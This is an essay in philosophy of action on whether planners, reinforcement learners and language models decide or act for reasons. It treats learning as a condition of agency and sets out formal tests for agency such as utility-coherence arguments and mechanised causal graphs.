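*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* takes a stricter view and treats deliberation with a model as a hallmark of genuine agency. It focuses on deliberation because humans and sophisticated artificial systems make decisions this way, and because theories linking free will to quantum physics try to explain it. These are good reasons to study deliberation, but they give no reason to think that the larva does nothing. The capacity to decide is better understood as the mark of one important kind of agency.

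### Whether a program that plans acts for reasons

Many programs can plan. Before choosing a move, a chess program examines a possible knight move, the likely replies, and its own answers to those. Programmers call this forward search. *Free Will Belief as a consequence of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as running a model of the world forward to look for good sequences of actions without performing them.

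Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He also argues that learners that search forward through a model can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons.

The lever example helps to explain why forward search might make this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a normative reason as one that favours an action. The fact that cheese now makes the rat ill is a reason to prefer R. This fact affects the planner but not the habitual system, and it affects the planner by a suitable route. It lowers the value of cheese, and therefore the value of L, which leads to cheese, but leaves the value of R unchanged. The planner therefore presses R because of the same fact that counts in favour of pressing it.

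Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, warns against confusing the reasons why something happens with the reasons for which someone acts. If someone misses a lecture because they overslept, oversleeping explains their absence, but it isn't a consideration they acted on. It would be one if they went to the doctor because they kept oversleeping. A robot's programming and surroundings similarly explain what it does, but this doesn't establish whether it acts on considerations that it takes to favour what it does.

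The planner represents that L leads to cheese and that cheese is worth nothing, but not that these facts count against L. This doesn't settle the matter against Butlin, because if acting for a reason always required a further thought that the reason was a good one, acting on that thought would seem to require another, and nobody could ever begin. At some point, taking a fact as a reason must simply be a matter of letting it influence one's actions in the right way. The planner does this with a small range of facts, so it can act for reasons in something like the limited sense that Hurley defends for animals. But it can't evaluate its preference for water, so it doesn't meet O'Brien's condition.

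Language models raise a harder version of the problem, because they can produce sentences about reasons without any guarantee that the reasons guide them. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that they cannot be morally responsible. His argument has these steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Commitment requires the agent to have states that mean something to the agent itself, and to regard its actions as its own.
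3. Agency of this kind is what free will amounts to, as far as responsibility is concerned.
4. Language models have neither the states nor the attitude to their actions that step 2 requires.
5. So language models are not morally responsible for anything.

A thermometer that shows 22 degrees in a cold room is malfunctioning, but it has not made a mistake, because the number has meaning only for the people who read it. By contrast, someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken.

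Keshet is right that picking words at random from a probability distribution is not choosing, for the same reason that chance gives O'Brien's computer no control. He extends the point to models that write out several lines of reasoning and then keep the most frequent or most consistent answer. He argues that such a model doesn't understand the candidates as competing reasons or endorse one of them.

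This is persuasive when a separate scoring program makes the selection. If a coding agent generates three repairs and a script keeps whichever passes the most tests, it is hard to credit the model with the choice. But suppose the model writes that a cache would need 200 megabytes, that the user's phone has only 100 to spare, and that it will therefore try something else. The last step in producing each word may still be random, but that leaves open what determined the probabilities. If the memory limit reliably shifts them away from the cache, it is guiding the selection. Keshet also describes training as a process that never uses the model's own samples. This is true of ordinary pre-training, but reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts.

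*Against Coercion* (2026) defends a lower standard, which it takes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A weakly reasons-responsive agent must have a mechanism that, in at least some alternative situation, would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. The agent need not choose well in general. The coding agent would meet this standard if it added the cache on learning that the phone had plenty of memory. The standard depends heavily on what counts as recognising a reason, since a thermostat also behaves differently when the temperature changes.

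*Against Coercion* argues that language models must already track their users' reasons to handle demanding requests, and asks why a system that responds to someone else's reasons could not respond to its own. But a system could track a person's reasons without having any of its own, just as a chess program can allow for its opponent's plans without sharing them. Evidence that the facts a model cites really change its choices would help the argument. Even then, Keshet could accept that the model was sensitive to reasons but deny that it was responsible, because his conditions for responsibility are stricter than the conditions for making a decision.

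### A table of every choice

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would talk like an intelligent person, but it would only be looking things up. We can build a similar system that looks up the planner's choices. Suppose the values of cheese and water are whole numbers from 0 to 10. A table with 11 × 11 = 121 rows can list the lever the planner would press for each pair of values. A system that uses this table makes all the same choices as the planner, such as pressing R when cheese is worth 0 and water 4.

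On the definition used here, the table doesn't decide, because the row it uses contains the name of a lever but nothing about cheese, water or the other lever. Meeting the definition therefore depends on more than behaviour, so even a perfect record in devaluation experiments could not prove that a system decides.

The two systems differ in ways that matter to anyone who wants to explain or alter them, even though they behave alike. If an engineer switches the pipes so that L delivers water and R delivers cheese, the planner needs to change two links in its model, while the table needs a new entry in every row where the values differ. With ten levers and ten foods, the planner needs ten links and ten values, but the table needs 11¹⁰ rows, or about 26 billion. If whoever filled in those rows did it by working out which food was worth more, they made the decisions in advance and the machine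 is only carrying them out.

The experiments are still good evidence about rats because a rat's brain has no room for a table with an entry for every situation it might meet. If a rat copes with new combinations of facts, it probably combines them as it goes along. An artificial network that learned to copy a planner's choices would be a less clear case. It would be far smaller than a table and might handle situations that nobody had worked out for it, but it might do so by many narrow rules of thumb. To find out whether it decides, researchers would need to look inside it for representations of options and outcomes. The Anthropic researchers found a small example of such representations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had features for possible rhymes.

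### Intentions

People often decide now what to do later. Someone who decides on Monday to take Friday's train may do nothing about it for days, so something has to preserve the decision. On Bratman's account, intentions do this. *Agents and Philosophy*, a survey of the ideas behind language-model agents, describes three features of plans on his account. They are partial, so Monday's plan can leave the choice of seat until later. They are hierarchical, so the plan to travel contains a smaller plan to buy a ticket. They also constrain later deliberation, so the traveller will turn down an invitation to lunch at home on Friday without reconsidering the trip.

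Bratman's theory directly influenced computer science. In 1995 Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff formalised the belief-desire-intention architecture, a program design that represents an agent's intentions separately from its beliefs and desires.

On Bratman's account, an agent forms an intention before planning. The intention ends deliberation about what to do and starts deliberation about how to do it. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning casts doubt on this order. The paper defines planning as "simulation of outcomes from future decisions using a model of the environment". An agent that plans this way evaluates an end by simulating the means that lead to it, so it selects the means and the end together.

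The evidence comes from two-stage tasks. Suppose that button A usually leads to a red room and button B usually leads to a blue one. A player presses A but ends up in the blue room and wins a prize there. A player who just repeats rewarded actions would press A again, but one with a model of the game would press B, because it is the more reliable way back to the blue room. People's first choices in such tasks often reflect both the probability of reaching each room and the rewards available there, as the paper's definition of planning would lead us to expect.

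This is a good objection to the idea that people first settle on an end and only then consider the means. Few people decide to visit Edinburgh before they have any idea how they would get there. But a simulation doesn't explain how an agent sticks to a plan between making it on Monday and carrying it out on Friday. Suppose a planner values the trip at about 50 and staying at home at about 49, and its estimates vary by a few points each time it runs the simulation. If it starts from scratch every morning, it may buy a ticket on Monday, cancel it on Tuesday and buy another on Wednesday, like the coding agent whose trade-off between speed and memory kept changing. An intention prevents this by stopping the agent from reconsidering the trip unless something important changes, such as the railway going on strike.

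A language-model agent can write a plan in its notes, but the plan works as an intention only if the model treats it as already decided. Suppose the plan is "first reproduce the crash, then fix it". The model is following an earlier decision if it reads this and goes on to the next step, but if it reconsiders the whole task every time it opens the file, the note is only a record of its earlier reasoning.

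### Alternatives in deterministic machines

Given its exact state and input, an ordinary computer can do only one thing, so someone could doubt that a program has any real choice. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that this does not rule out choice, or even free will. He thinks a system has free will if it meets three conditions: it must be an intentional agent, it must have alternative possibilities to choose from, and its intentional states must make the difference to its actions.

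A belief makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted that way without the belief, but would still have done so with it in slightly different circumstances. Suppose a coding agent leaves out a cache because it believes the phone is short of memory. If it would otherwise have added the cache, and would have left it out however the user had worded the request, its belief made the difference. The exact pattern of activations did not make the difference, because many other patterns would have led to the same action.

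List argues that such a system has alternatives, based on how we explain what agents do. A political scientist who explains a vote by the voter's preferences assumes that the voter could have picked another party. List argues that if the best explanation of an AI system's behaviour relies on the same kind of assumption, we have good reason to believe that the system has alternatives too, just as we believe in gravity because it is part of our best explanations of falling objects.

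List requires less for a system to have alternatives than O'Brien's Decision condition does. He asks which options we must attribute to a system to explain it, and he allows the system to evaluate them quickly and instinctively. O'Brien asks whether the options seem open to the agent. Her cat might therefore have alternatives in List's sense, because we explain its retreat by its fear of the dog, even though it doesn't represent any alternatives.

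List deals with determinism by distinguishing levels of description. At the lowest level, the complete state of the hardware fixes what happens next. A description in terms of beliefs and goals leaves out most of that detail, so it may be compatible with several actions. For example, two runs of a coding agent might start with the same information and goal but use different random numbers to select their words. One run might begin by reading the error log and the other by running the tests. Each run is deterministic once we include the random numbers, but both first steps are possible given what the agent believes and wants.

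The argument shows that determinism in the hardware doesn't imply determinism at the level of beliefs and goals. But this openness alone is not much use to an agent, because if its beliefs and goals leave two actions possible and random numbers settle which one occurs, that part of the outcome is luck. List's account doesn't require choices to be unpredictable. He always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict it, but he still considers it his choice. In his account, an agent has control because its states make a difference to what it does. He distinguishes the levels only to answer the objection that the agent had nothing to choose between.

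List also limits the conclusion. A simple chess computer seems to choose among moves, but we could equally describe it by a rule that takes each position to the next. He denies that it has free will, because he thinks we should attribute choice only when doing so clearly explains more. His footnote raises a difficulty. If we can state the rule only by referring to the program's objective function, the score by which it ranks moves, then the new description has not eliminated choice. Listing the moves one by one instead would take a table far too large to build. A chess program that searches ahead compares options as part of how it works, whichever description we prefer.

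Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, sees a different limit on what a reinforcement learner can choose. Suppose its designer set it up to receive reward for cheese but not for grapes. It might pick grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which lever delivers them. But as long as it knows what its actions lead to and makes no errors, it can only pick cheese. Making it choose at random some of the time would not help. Sripada concludes that such a learner is not truly morally responsible for what it does, and that people wouldn't be either if we turned out to be reinforcement learners.

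The learner still decides in the sense defined here, because it compares the options and would choose differently if their outcomes or values changed. People also rule out some options because of their values. Martin Luther reportedly told his judges that he could only stand by his criticism of the Church. Dennett took this as an example of a free choice without alternatives. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values. The same reply applies to the learner and its grapes, although Luther may have had more influence over his values than the learner has over its rewards.

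List's main rivals hold that agency involves a two-way power, a view that O'Brien associates with work by Maria Alvarez in 2013. A two-way power is one that its owner can either use or not use in the same circumstances, as people can usually raise an arm or leave it where it is. A lump of sugar has only a one-way power to dissolve, because it can't avoid dissolving once it is in hot water. On this view, a planner that compares 0 with 4 and always presses R also seems to have only a one-way power, however many options it represents.

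If "the same circumstances" include all of an agent's beliefs and values, Luther seems to lack the power too, and so does a parent who could never bring themselves to harm their child. If they exclude beliefs and values, the planner has the power, because in the same box it would press L if it valued cheese at 10. A defender could say that Luther has the power to recant even though he is certain not to use it, while the planner has no such power. They would then have to explain what the difference is. It can't be a difference in behaviour, because each of them does the same thing every time, and adding a random number generator to the planner would not give it that power.

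## The capacity to learn

Luther and the planner may differ in how they came to be the way they are. Luther reached his convictions through years of study and argument, while an engineer may have typed in the planner's numbers. Some philosophers think this kind of difference decides whether something is an agent. Their point concerns how a system's behavior is explained, not how capable the system is. A programmer could in principle write a chess program by hand that played exactly as well as one that had learned the game, but only the learner's moves would be explained partly by its own history with the game.

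### Dretske on learning and meaning

In 1988 the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain how the meaning of a thought could affect what a body does, given that nerves and muscles seem to account for every movement. He distinguished triggering causes, which start a process, from structuring causes, which explain why the system is arranged so that the trigger has that result. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, give the example of a thermostat that someone has connected to a garage door. On a hot day, a metal strip bends and closes a circuit, which opens the door. The rise in temperature triggers this, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat controls the door and not the heating. The structuring cause explains that, and is perhaps the owner's wish to let the dog out in warm weather.

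*Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* restates Dretske's proposal that biological events trigger behaviour but facts about representation can be among its structuring causes. His main example was a rat that gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. Some state of the rat's visual system, C, indicates the light, meaning that C reliably occurs when the light is on. At first C doesn't affect pressing. But the rat sometimes presses by chance during C and gets food, and C gradually comes to cause pressing. If C had not indicated the light, pressing during C would not have reliably brought food, and the connection would not have formed. So what C indicates helps explain why C now causes pressing.

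C has also acquired the function of indicating the light, so it can now be wrong, for example if something else sets it off in the dark. Dretske regarded C as a simple belief. He identified a basic desire for food with the rat's tendency to form such connections when a movement brings food.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, states the resulting test for action as three conditions:

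1. An internal state of the system correlates with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

A thermostat fails the test because it did not learn to switch the heating on. An engineer connected its strip to the heating because the strip indicates the temperature, so the engineer's beliefs and plans explain the connection.

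Dennett objected in 1991 that evolution or design could set up the same kind of connection, so it was unclear why only learning should count. Butlin replies that without the learning requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits that this reply is unsatisfying. A defender of Dretske could add that natural selection worked on the plant's ancestors, whereas the rat formed the connection through its own experience. This difference matters to agency only if an agent's behaviour must have an explanation within its own lifetime, which is what Dennett was questioning.

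Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, argues that C acquires its meaning too late to explain why it came to cause pressing. On Dretske's account, C gets the function of indicating the light only once it already causes pressing, so only the earlier correlation can explain why it came to do so. This is a serious problem for Dretske's attempt to give meaning itself a causal role. It does less damage to the claim that learning matters, because the correlation still shaped the rat's behaviour through the rat's experience.

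Ludwig also points out that beliefs are more flexible than C. Training ties C to a single movement, but someone who believes that a colleague has insulted them may return the insult, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. Lockery and Stich likewise conclude that Dretske's account fits what neuroscientists knew about conditioning in animals but is a poor model of human belief. His account might still describe simpler agents well.

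### Learning what an output leads to

Butlin accepts the learning requirement but thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His counterexample is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, AlexNet gave every category a probability and then received the correct label. The training procedure adjusted its connections to make that label more likely. A pattern of activity that correlated with pictures of pandas came to produce the answer "panda" because of that correlation, so AlexNet meets all three conditions. But Butlin thinks AlexNet isn't an agent, because it performs a function, as a heart does, without pursuing any goal.

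Engineers call this kind of training supervised learning. The label gives the correct output, and the program's answer has no effect on which image comes next. A reinforcement learner receives only a reward and a new situation, which depends partly on what it has just done. To do well, it may have to give up a small reward now to reach a situation where it can get a larger one.

Suppose a program starts each trip at a junction. Going left pays 1 and ends the trip. Going right pays 0 but leads to a second room, where going on pays 5 and ends the trip. The program discounts a payment by a factor of 0.9 for each step it has to wait, so at the junction the 5 is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Nobody tells the program where the payments are. It uses a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each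 step it calculates an error:

error = r + 0.9 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the payment the program has just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action there, which is 0 if the trip has ended. The program then adjusts Q(s, a) to reduce the error. It would normally correct only part of the error each time, but to keep the numbers simple, suppose that it corrects all of it and tries both routes before settling on one.

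| | Junction, left | Junction, right | Second room, on |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After trip 1 (left) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After trip 2 (right) | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| After trip 3 (right) | 1 | 4.5 | 5 |

On the second trip, the right turn gets no credit, because the program has not yet learned that the second room has any value. On the third trip, the error for the right turn is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. From then on, the program goes right whenever it picks the action with the highest value. It does so because of where the turn leads, even though the turn itself has never brought a reward.

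AlexNet's training has no term for the next situation. If AlexNet gives "panda" a probability of 0.2 and the label is "panda", training raises that probability, whatever image comes next. An engineer could train a classifier to go right by labelling the junction "right", but then whoever wrote the label would have worked out where the routes led.

Butlin therefore amends Dretske's account. An agent must produce some of its outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. Such a process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and works to increase a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode. The program need not represent where its actions lead. Monte Carlo control, for example, averages the total reward that followed each action over many complete trips, which would also give the right turn a value of 4.5. But Butlin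 excludes a robot whose programmer wrote out an efficient route through a maze, a program that plans with a model its programmer supplied, and a classifier trained to copy a reinforcement learner's every move.

Butlin connects these histories with goals. Biologists commonly say that the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping caused hearts to persist through natural selection. The right turn similarly persists because it leads to reward, so the program's turns have a standard by which they succeed or fail. He attributes the goal to the whole program because the whole program interacts with its surroundings over the trip.

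The amendment excludes some surprising cases. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly picks one of several options and learns which gives the most reward, but its choices never change the situation it faces. Butlin says that programs for these problems are not generally agents. Yet such a program also repeats an output because of what it brought about, and differs from the program at the junction only in getting its reward immediately. It is hard to see why one extra step before the reward should turn an output into an action. The contrast with AlexNet is more convincing, because AlexNet would have received the same label whatever answer it gave.

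### Owning the mechanism

*The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz, 2016) gives another reason for thinking that agents must learn. Räz holds that agents control what they do, and that this control requires them to own the mechanism behind their actions. In his view, people come to own this mechanism "by pushing the world, and by noting how the world pushes back".

One example is Projective Simulation, a program whose memory is a network of "clips", each recording something it has perceived or done. When the program perceives something, it activates the matching clip. The activation then jumps at random along the links between clips, following stronger links more often, until it reaches an action, which the program performs. In more elaborate versions, the activation can pass through several clips first, so the program can recombine past experiences before acting. Briegel (2012), in *On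 creative machines and the physical origins of freedom*, credits a program of this kind with a primitive form of creativity and freedom.

In the simplest test, an attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the program has to move the same way to block it. Every link from an arrow to a move starts with a weight of 1. The probability of a move is the weight of its link divided by the total weight of the links from that arrow. Each successful block adds 1 to the weight of the link the program used. When the program first sees a right arrow, it has a 1/2 chance of moving right. That chance rises to 2/3 after one success and 9/10 after eight.

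Räz denies that the program's first move is an action, since the designers chose the structure and chance determined the rest. After training, the weights reflect the program's own encounters, and he is willing to call its moves very rudimentary actions. He compares this program with one that has fixed instructions to follow the arrows and another that always moves at random. The program with fixed instructions blocks every attack from the start, but neither of these two can acquire a mechanism of its own.

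If the arrows reverse their meaning after 250 rounds, the program with fixed instructions fails every time from then on. In simulations, the success rate of one version of the learner fell from over 90 per cent to under 10 per cent and then recovered. Versions whose weights gradually faded back towards their starting values recovered faster, but this forgetting also limited the highest success rate they could reach.

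Projective Simulation can also learn from delayed rewards. In a maze of 6 by 9 squares, it receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. Each link it uses "glows" for a while, and when the reward arrives, the links that still glow most get the most credit. With practice, its average journey fell from several hundred steps to around 15, close to the minimum of 14. The glow serves the same purpose as Q-learning's term for the next situation, so this version seems to meet Butlin's condition too.

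Räz also considers a cleverer program with fixed instructions, which repeats a move that worked and switches after one that failed. It copes easily with the reversal. He denies that it is an agent, because its designers settled in advance how it would respond to every possible history. But the designers of Projective Simulation also chose its learning rule, which determines the probability of every move after every possible history. They left only the random jumps open, and Räz agrees that chance gives a program no control. He accepts that the fixed rule is a limitation and describes versions that can add links to their own networks, but the designers also choose the rule for adding links.

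Räz has a better point when he observes that the designers of the cleverer program had foreseen the reversal. Learning lets a system cope with situations nobody foresaw, which makes it less dependent on its designers, but this independence is a matter of degree. Learning also doesn't guarantee that the resulting behavior is the system's own. Someone who controls every reward can train Projective Simulation to make whatever moves they like, almost as predictably as if they had set the weights by hand.

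Briegel and Thomas Müller argued in 2015 that Projective Simulation should count as an agent because its outputs come from a memory based on its own history. They return to the problem in their book *Projective Simulation in Action* (2025), about how agency, which they treat as a precondition of free will, fits into the physical world.

### Agents without a history of learning

When a spider walks across a table, it directly controls the movements of its legs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt gave this example in 1978 to show that animals are active in a low-level sense. If a newly hatched spider that has never learned anything places its legs to suit the surface and turns aside at the edge, it seems to be walking in exactly the same sense as an older spider.

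The biologist Konrad Lorenz called such behaviour innate. As *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* recounts, Daniel Lehrman replied in 1953 that even behaviour typical of a whole species has to develop in each animal and is not already present in its genes. Lehrman's point does not support the view that agency requires learning, because nerves can develop without feedback about whether the movements they will produce succeed.

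Dretske could say that the newly hatched spider behaves but doesn't act, because no thought governs its movements. Learning would then be required for intentional agency, and the spider would be a minimal agent, like the bacterium swimming towards food. Räz can't give this answer so easily, since he sets out to describe a thin kind of agency that doesn't require reasons or intentions.

Davidson's 1987 Swampman case tests the requirement on a much more sophisticated creature. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a living man. The duplicate, Swampman, has the man's abilities but has never learned anything. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. Ludwig takes the opposite view of someone who has existed for only five minutes, and thinks we would be perfectly comfortable explaining that person's actions by their reasons. If Swampman opens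 a window, the obvious explanation is that he wants some fresh air.

*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* defends the importance of history. In the real world, anything that walks and quacks like a duck is almost certainly a duck, because lifelike impostors are so improbable. The rule may not hold in a story that stipulates such an impostor. Our intuitions about Swampman could therefore mislead us, though this argument does not establish that they do.

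Swampman's history seems to matter more to what his thoughts are about than to whether he acts. His apparent memory of a holiday in Paris may not be about Paris, because he has had no contact with the city. But when he shuts a window, he will push harder if it sticks, and he will shut it again if rain blows in. Adjustments like these distinguish someone deliberately lowering a friend on a rope from Davidson's nervous climber. On Butlin's view, Swampman would become an agent gradually as he learned, even if the way he controlled his hands stayed the same.

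Engineers routinely duplicate trained networks by copying them to other machines. A copy has learned nothing since it was made, but its abilities come from the original's training. Someone who thinks an agent must have a history of learning can therefore say that the copy inherits one. They would still have to deny agency to a network that had acquired the same settings by chance, even if the two always behaved identically.

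### Learning now and learning within a context

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Engineers often fix the parameters once a system performs well enough. If they did this after the third trip in the example, the program would keep what it had learned but could learn nothing more, so it would keep going right even if someone moved the payment of 5 to the left-hand route.

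If being an agent meant being able to learn in the right way, freezing the parameters would end the program's agency, even though its next trip would be the same. The untrained program, which wanders at random, would already be an agent. Butlin prefers to start from actions, which he defines as outputs that result from the right kind of learning. On this view, the program becomes an agent gradually during training and remains one when it is frozen. He seems to be right about the frozen program, since a person who could no longer learn anything new would still be acting when they made tea the way they always had. Some formal tests of agency avoid the issue by counting the training process as part of the system.

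A language model with frozen parameters can still change how it responds during a conversation, because it calculates each new word from the text before it. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, a few examples of colour codes in its input enabled GPT-3 to match further colours. The agent investigating a crash might discover that one test command doesn't work on the user's machine and use another for the rest of the task. In a new conversation it would make the same mistake again, unless it had saved the discovery in a file.

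| System | Has learned | Can change its stored settings | Can adapt without changing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swampman at first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Q-learning program before its first trip | No | Yes | No |
| The same program, frozen after training | Yes | No | No |
| Language model with fixed parameters | Yes | No | Yes |

In-context learning can count as learning even though the model's parameters are frozen. Räz requires the mechanism that produces an action to change through experience, which seems to exclude a frozen model, because it is a fixed function from text to probabilities. But if the program at the junction kept its three values in a text file, which it read before each move and updated afterwards, only its input would change, and it would still learn the way to the payment of 5 exactly as before. The division between parameters and input depends on how an engineer has built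 the system, so whether the system learns can't depend on it. A better test is whether the results of the system's earlier outputs improve its later ones, in situations that nobody worked out for it beforehand.

The junction could be such a test. A researcher could let a model try both routes, with unfamiliar names and payments so that it could not rely on remembering the puzzle, and then see which route it took next. If it reliably gave up the immediate payment for the larger one, it would have learned within the conversation what its outputs led to.

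The 2026 experiments by Smolin and Wilder and by Yamin and colleagues showed that a model's estimates depend on what it has just read, but neither study tested whether models got better at a task by trying it repeatedly.

On Butlin's account, what a model learned before its parameters were fixed also matters. He argued in 2022 that models with only pre-training are not agents, because in pre-training a model's outputs never affect its next input. In a conversation, by contrast, each word the model writes becomes part of its input. He also wrote that a chatbot could come to act if it could predict how a user would respond to a remark, evaluate where the conversation might go from there, and choose its words accordingly.

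Reinforcement learning is another way for a model to meet Butlin's condition. If developers reward a coding agent only when the repaired program runs, training can reinforce an early command to read the error log because of the repair it later makes possible. A model trained this way meets the condition, at least for the outputs that this training explains. Pre-training may still explain much of how it writes.

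In continual learning, unlike learning within a conversation, the system keeps changing its parameters as it works. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) complain that researchers usually treat learning as finding the solution to a task, after which the learner can stop. They recommend that the field also study agents that never stop adapting. In 2026, developers still generally keep a language model's parameters fixed while people use it, and make lasting changes by training and releasing a new version.

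New learning can destroy old learning, which is one reason for caution. DQN, a program that combined Q-learning with a neural network, reached human-level scores on Atari video games in 2015. Its developers had to train it separately on each game, because learning a new game made it lose the ability to play the previous one. Projective Simulation had a milder form of the problem. The forgetting that helped it adapt to the reversed arrows also made it less reliable while the arrows' meaning stayed the same. Fixing a model's parameters avoids this problem and also means that people use the same model the developers tested.

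## Formal and experimental tests for agency

Philosophers disagree about whether frozen networks and newly hatched spiders are agents, partly because they disagree about what beliefs and goals are. Some researchers hope to detect agency without settling that question first. Their tests use only what a system does, or would do if its circumstances changed.

### Why any behaviour maximises something

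One obvious test comes from economics. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states a classic theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Suppose someone can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, and meets two technical conditions about mixing gambles and about small changes in probability. Then there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome o a number, such that they prefer gamble L to gamble M exactly when

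Σ L(o) × u(o) > Σ M(o) × u(o)

where L(o) and M(o) are the probabilities of o under each gamble. It is tempting to conclude that something is an agent if it behaves as if it were maximising a utility function.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that everything passes this test, because we can always choose a utility function u that a system's behaviour maximises. For example, a faulty robot arm might jerk left, right, right and then stop. If u is 1 for that sequence and 0 for the other seven possible sequences of three jerks, the arm achieves the highest utility available, so it behaves exactly like something that wanted to jerk in that order. The same method works for systems that respond to their surroundings, if u is 1 for every history in which the system does what it would in fact do and 0 for every other. Even a coding agent that adds and removes the same cache all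 day then counts as a perfect maximiser.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces the argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function isn't enough to make behaviour goal-directed. The comment accepts this reasoning, and anyone who agrees that the faulty arm has no goal should accept it too.

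The same trick can make the victim of a money pump look rational. Suppose a woman pays a penny for each of three swaps and ends up with the apple she started with. If she cares only about which fruit she has, she has wasted three pennies. But if she enjoys trading, she has bought what she wanted. Her behaviour is a mistake only if we assume some limit on what she could care about.

One such limit is that utility may depend only on the outcome, not on the route to it. This rules out little if we watch the arm once, because we can always assign the highest utility to the position where it ended up. It rules out more if we vary the starting point. Suppose each jerk moves the arm one place. Starting from 0, left-right-right takes it to 1, although it could have reached 3. Starting from 2, the same jerks take it to 3, although it could have reached 1. No utility function over final positions explains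 both results unless it ranks 1 and 3 equally. We therefore also have to exclude functions that are indifferent among all outcomes, since these fit any behaviour.

Limiting utility to outcomes is too strict for people, who often care how outcomes come about. A chess player, for example, may want to win but not by cheating. Another approach allows utility to depend on anything but prefers simple functions, such as "it wants to win", to a long list of approved moves. Both approaches restrict the utility function because the idea of maximising is not enough to identify agents.

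Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that orderly preferences are still connected to goals. As Levine explains, something that pays to trade in circles ends up poorer, so competition may favour systems that behave like maximisers. This argument concerns which systems are likely to survive or be built, and doesn't establish whether a particular system is an agent.

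### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. The faulty arm is not an agent by this test, because it would go on jerking left, right, right whatever effects these movements had. Nor is a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that has set the most profitable price is an agent, because it would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

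Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can set off left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Setting off right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 chance of cheese, while setting off left gives it 0.3. The method builds a diagram called a mechanised causal graph:

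1. Draw the ordinary variables and their effects. The mouse's choice D affects its position X, which affects whether it gets the cheese, U. So the graph begins as D → X → U.
2. Add a mechanism variable for each of these. M_D is the rule by which the mouse chooses, M_X is the slipperiness of the ice, and M_U is where the cheese tends to be.
3. Change one mechanism at a time and see whether the others respond. If the cheese moves mostly to the left, the mouse's rule changes, so there is an arrow from M_U to M_D. There is also an arrow from M_X to M_D, because the rule changes if the ice starts to reverse most moves. A change in the rule affects neither the ice nor the cheese, so no arrows run back.
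4. Repeat these changes after cutting some of the ordinary effects, to find out what the mouse is responding to.

| Situation | Chance of cheese if it sets off left | Chance if it sets off right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | 0.3 | 0.7 | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.3 | Left |
| Ice reverses most moves (p = 0.25) | 0.7 | 0.3 | Left |
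| A coin toss decides whether it gets cheese, wherever it is | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| A coin toss decides its position, whatever it chooses | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |

In the fourth situation, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. Nothing in the graph is downstream of the cheese, so no similar cut would stop the mouse from responding to M_U. In the last situation, the mouse stops adapting to the cheese too, because its choice has no effect. The method therefore classifies U as the mouse's goal and D as a decision, without anyone specifying in advance which variable is which.

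The changes have to last long enough for the mouse to find out about them. If an experimenter moved the cheese once without warning, the mouse would set off right as usual, and this would show nothing about its goals. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine many trials, so that the mouse can learn from earlier ones. With people, the experimenter could explain the change instead. The method avoids a theory of belief, but the experimenter still has to judge whether the system has had a fair chance to notice the change, because a creature that fails to adapt might have no goal or might just learn slowly.

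Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers the correct graph under certain assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent responds to every change with the best possible policy. Real animals and programs don't, and when the assumptions fail, the method may label something a decision when it isn't one. Decades earlier, the psychologists who devalued rats' food used a similar intervention, but looked only for a difference in how often the rats pressed the lever. For creatures that make mistakes, such a difference is more realistic evidence than a perfect response.

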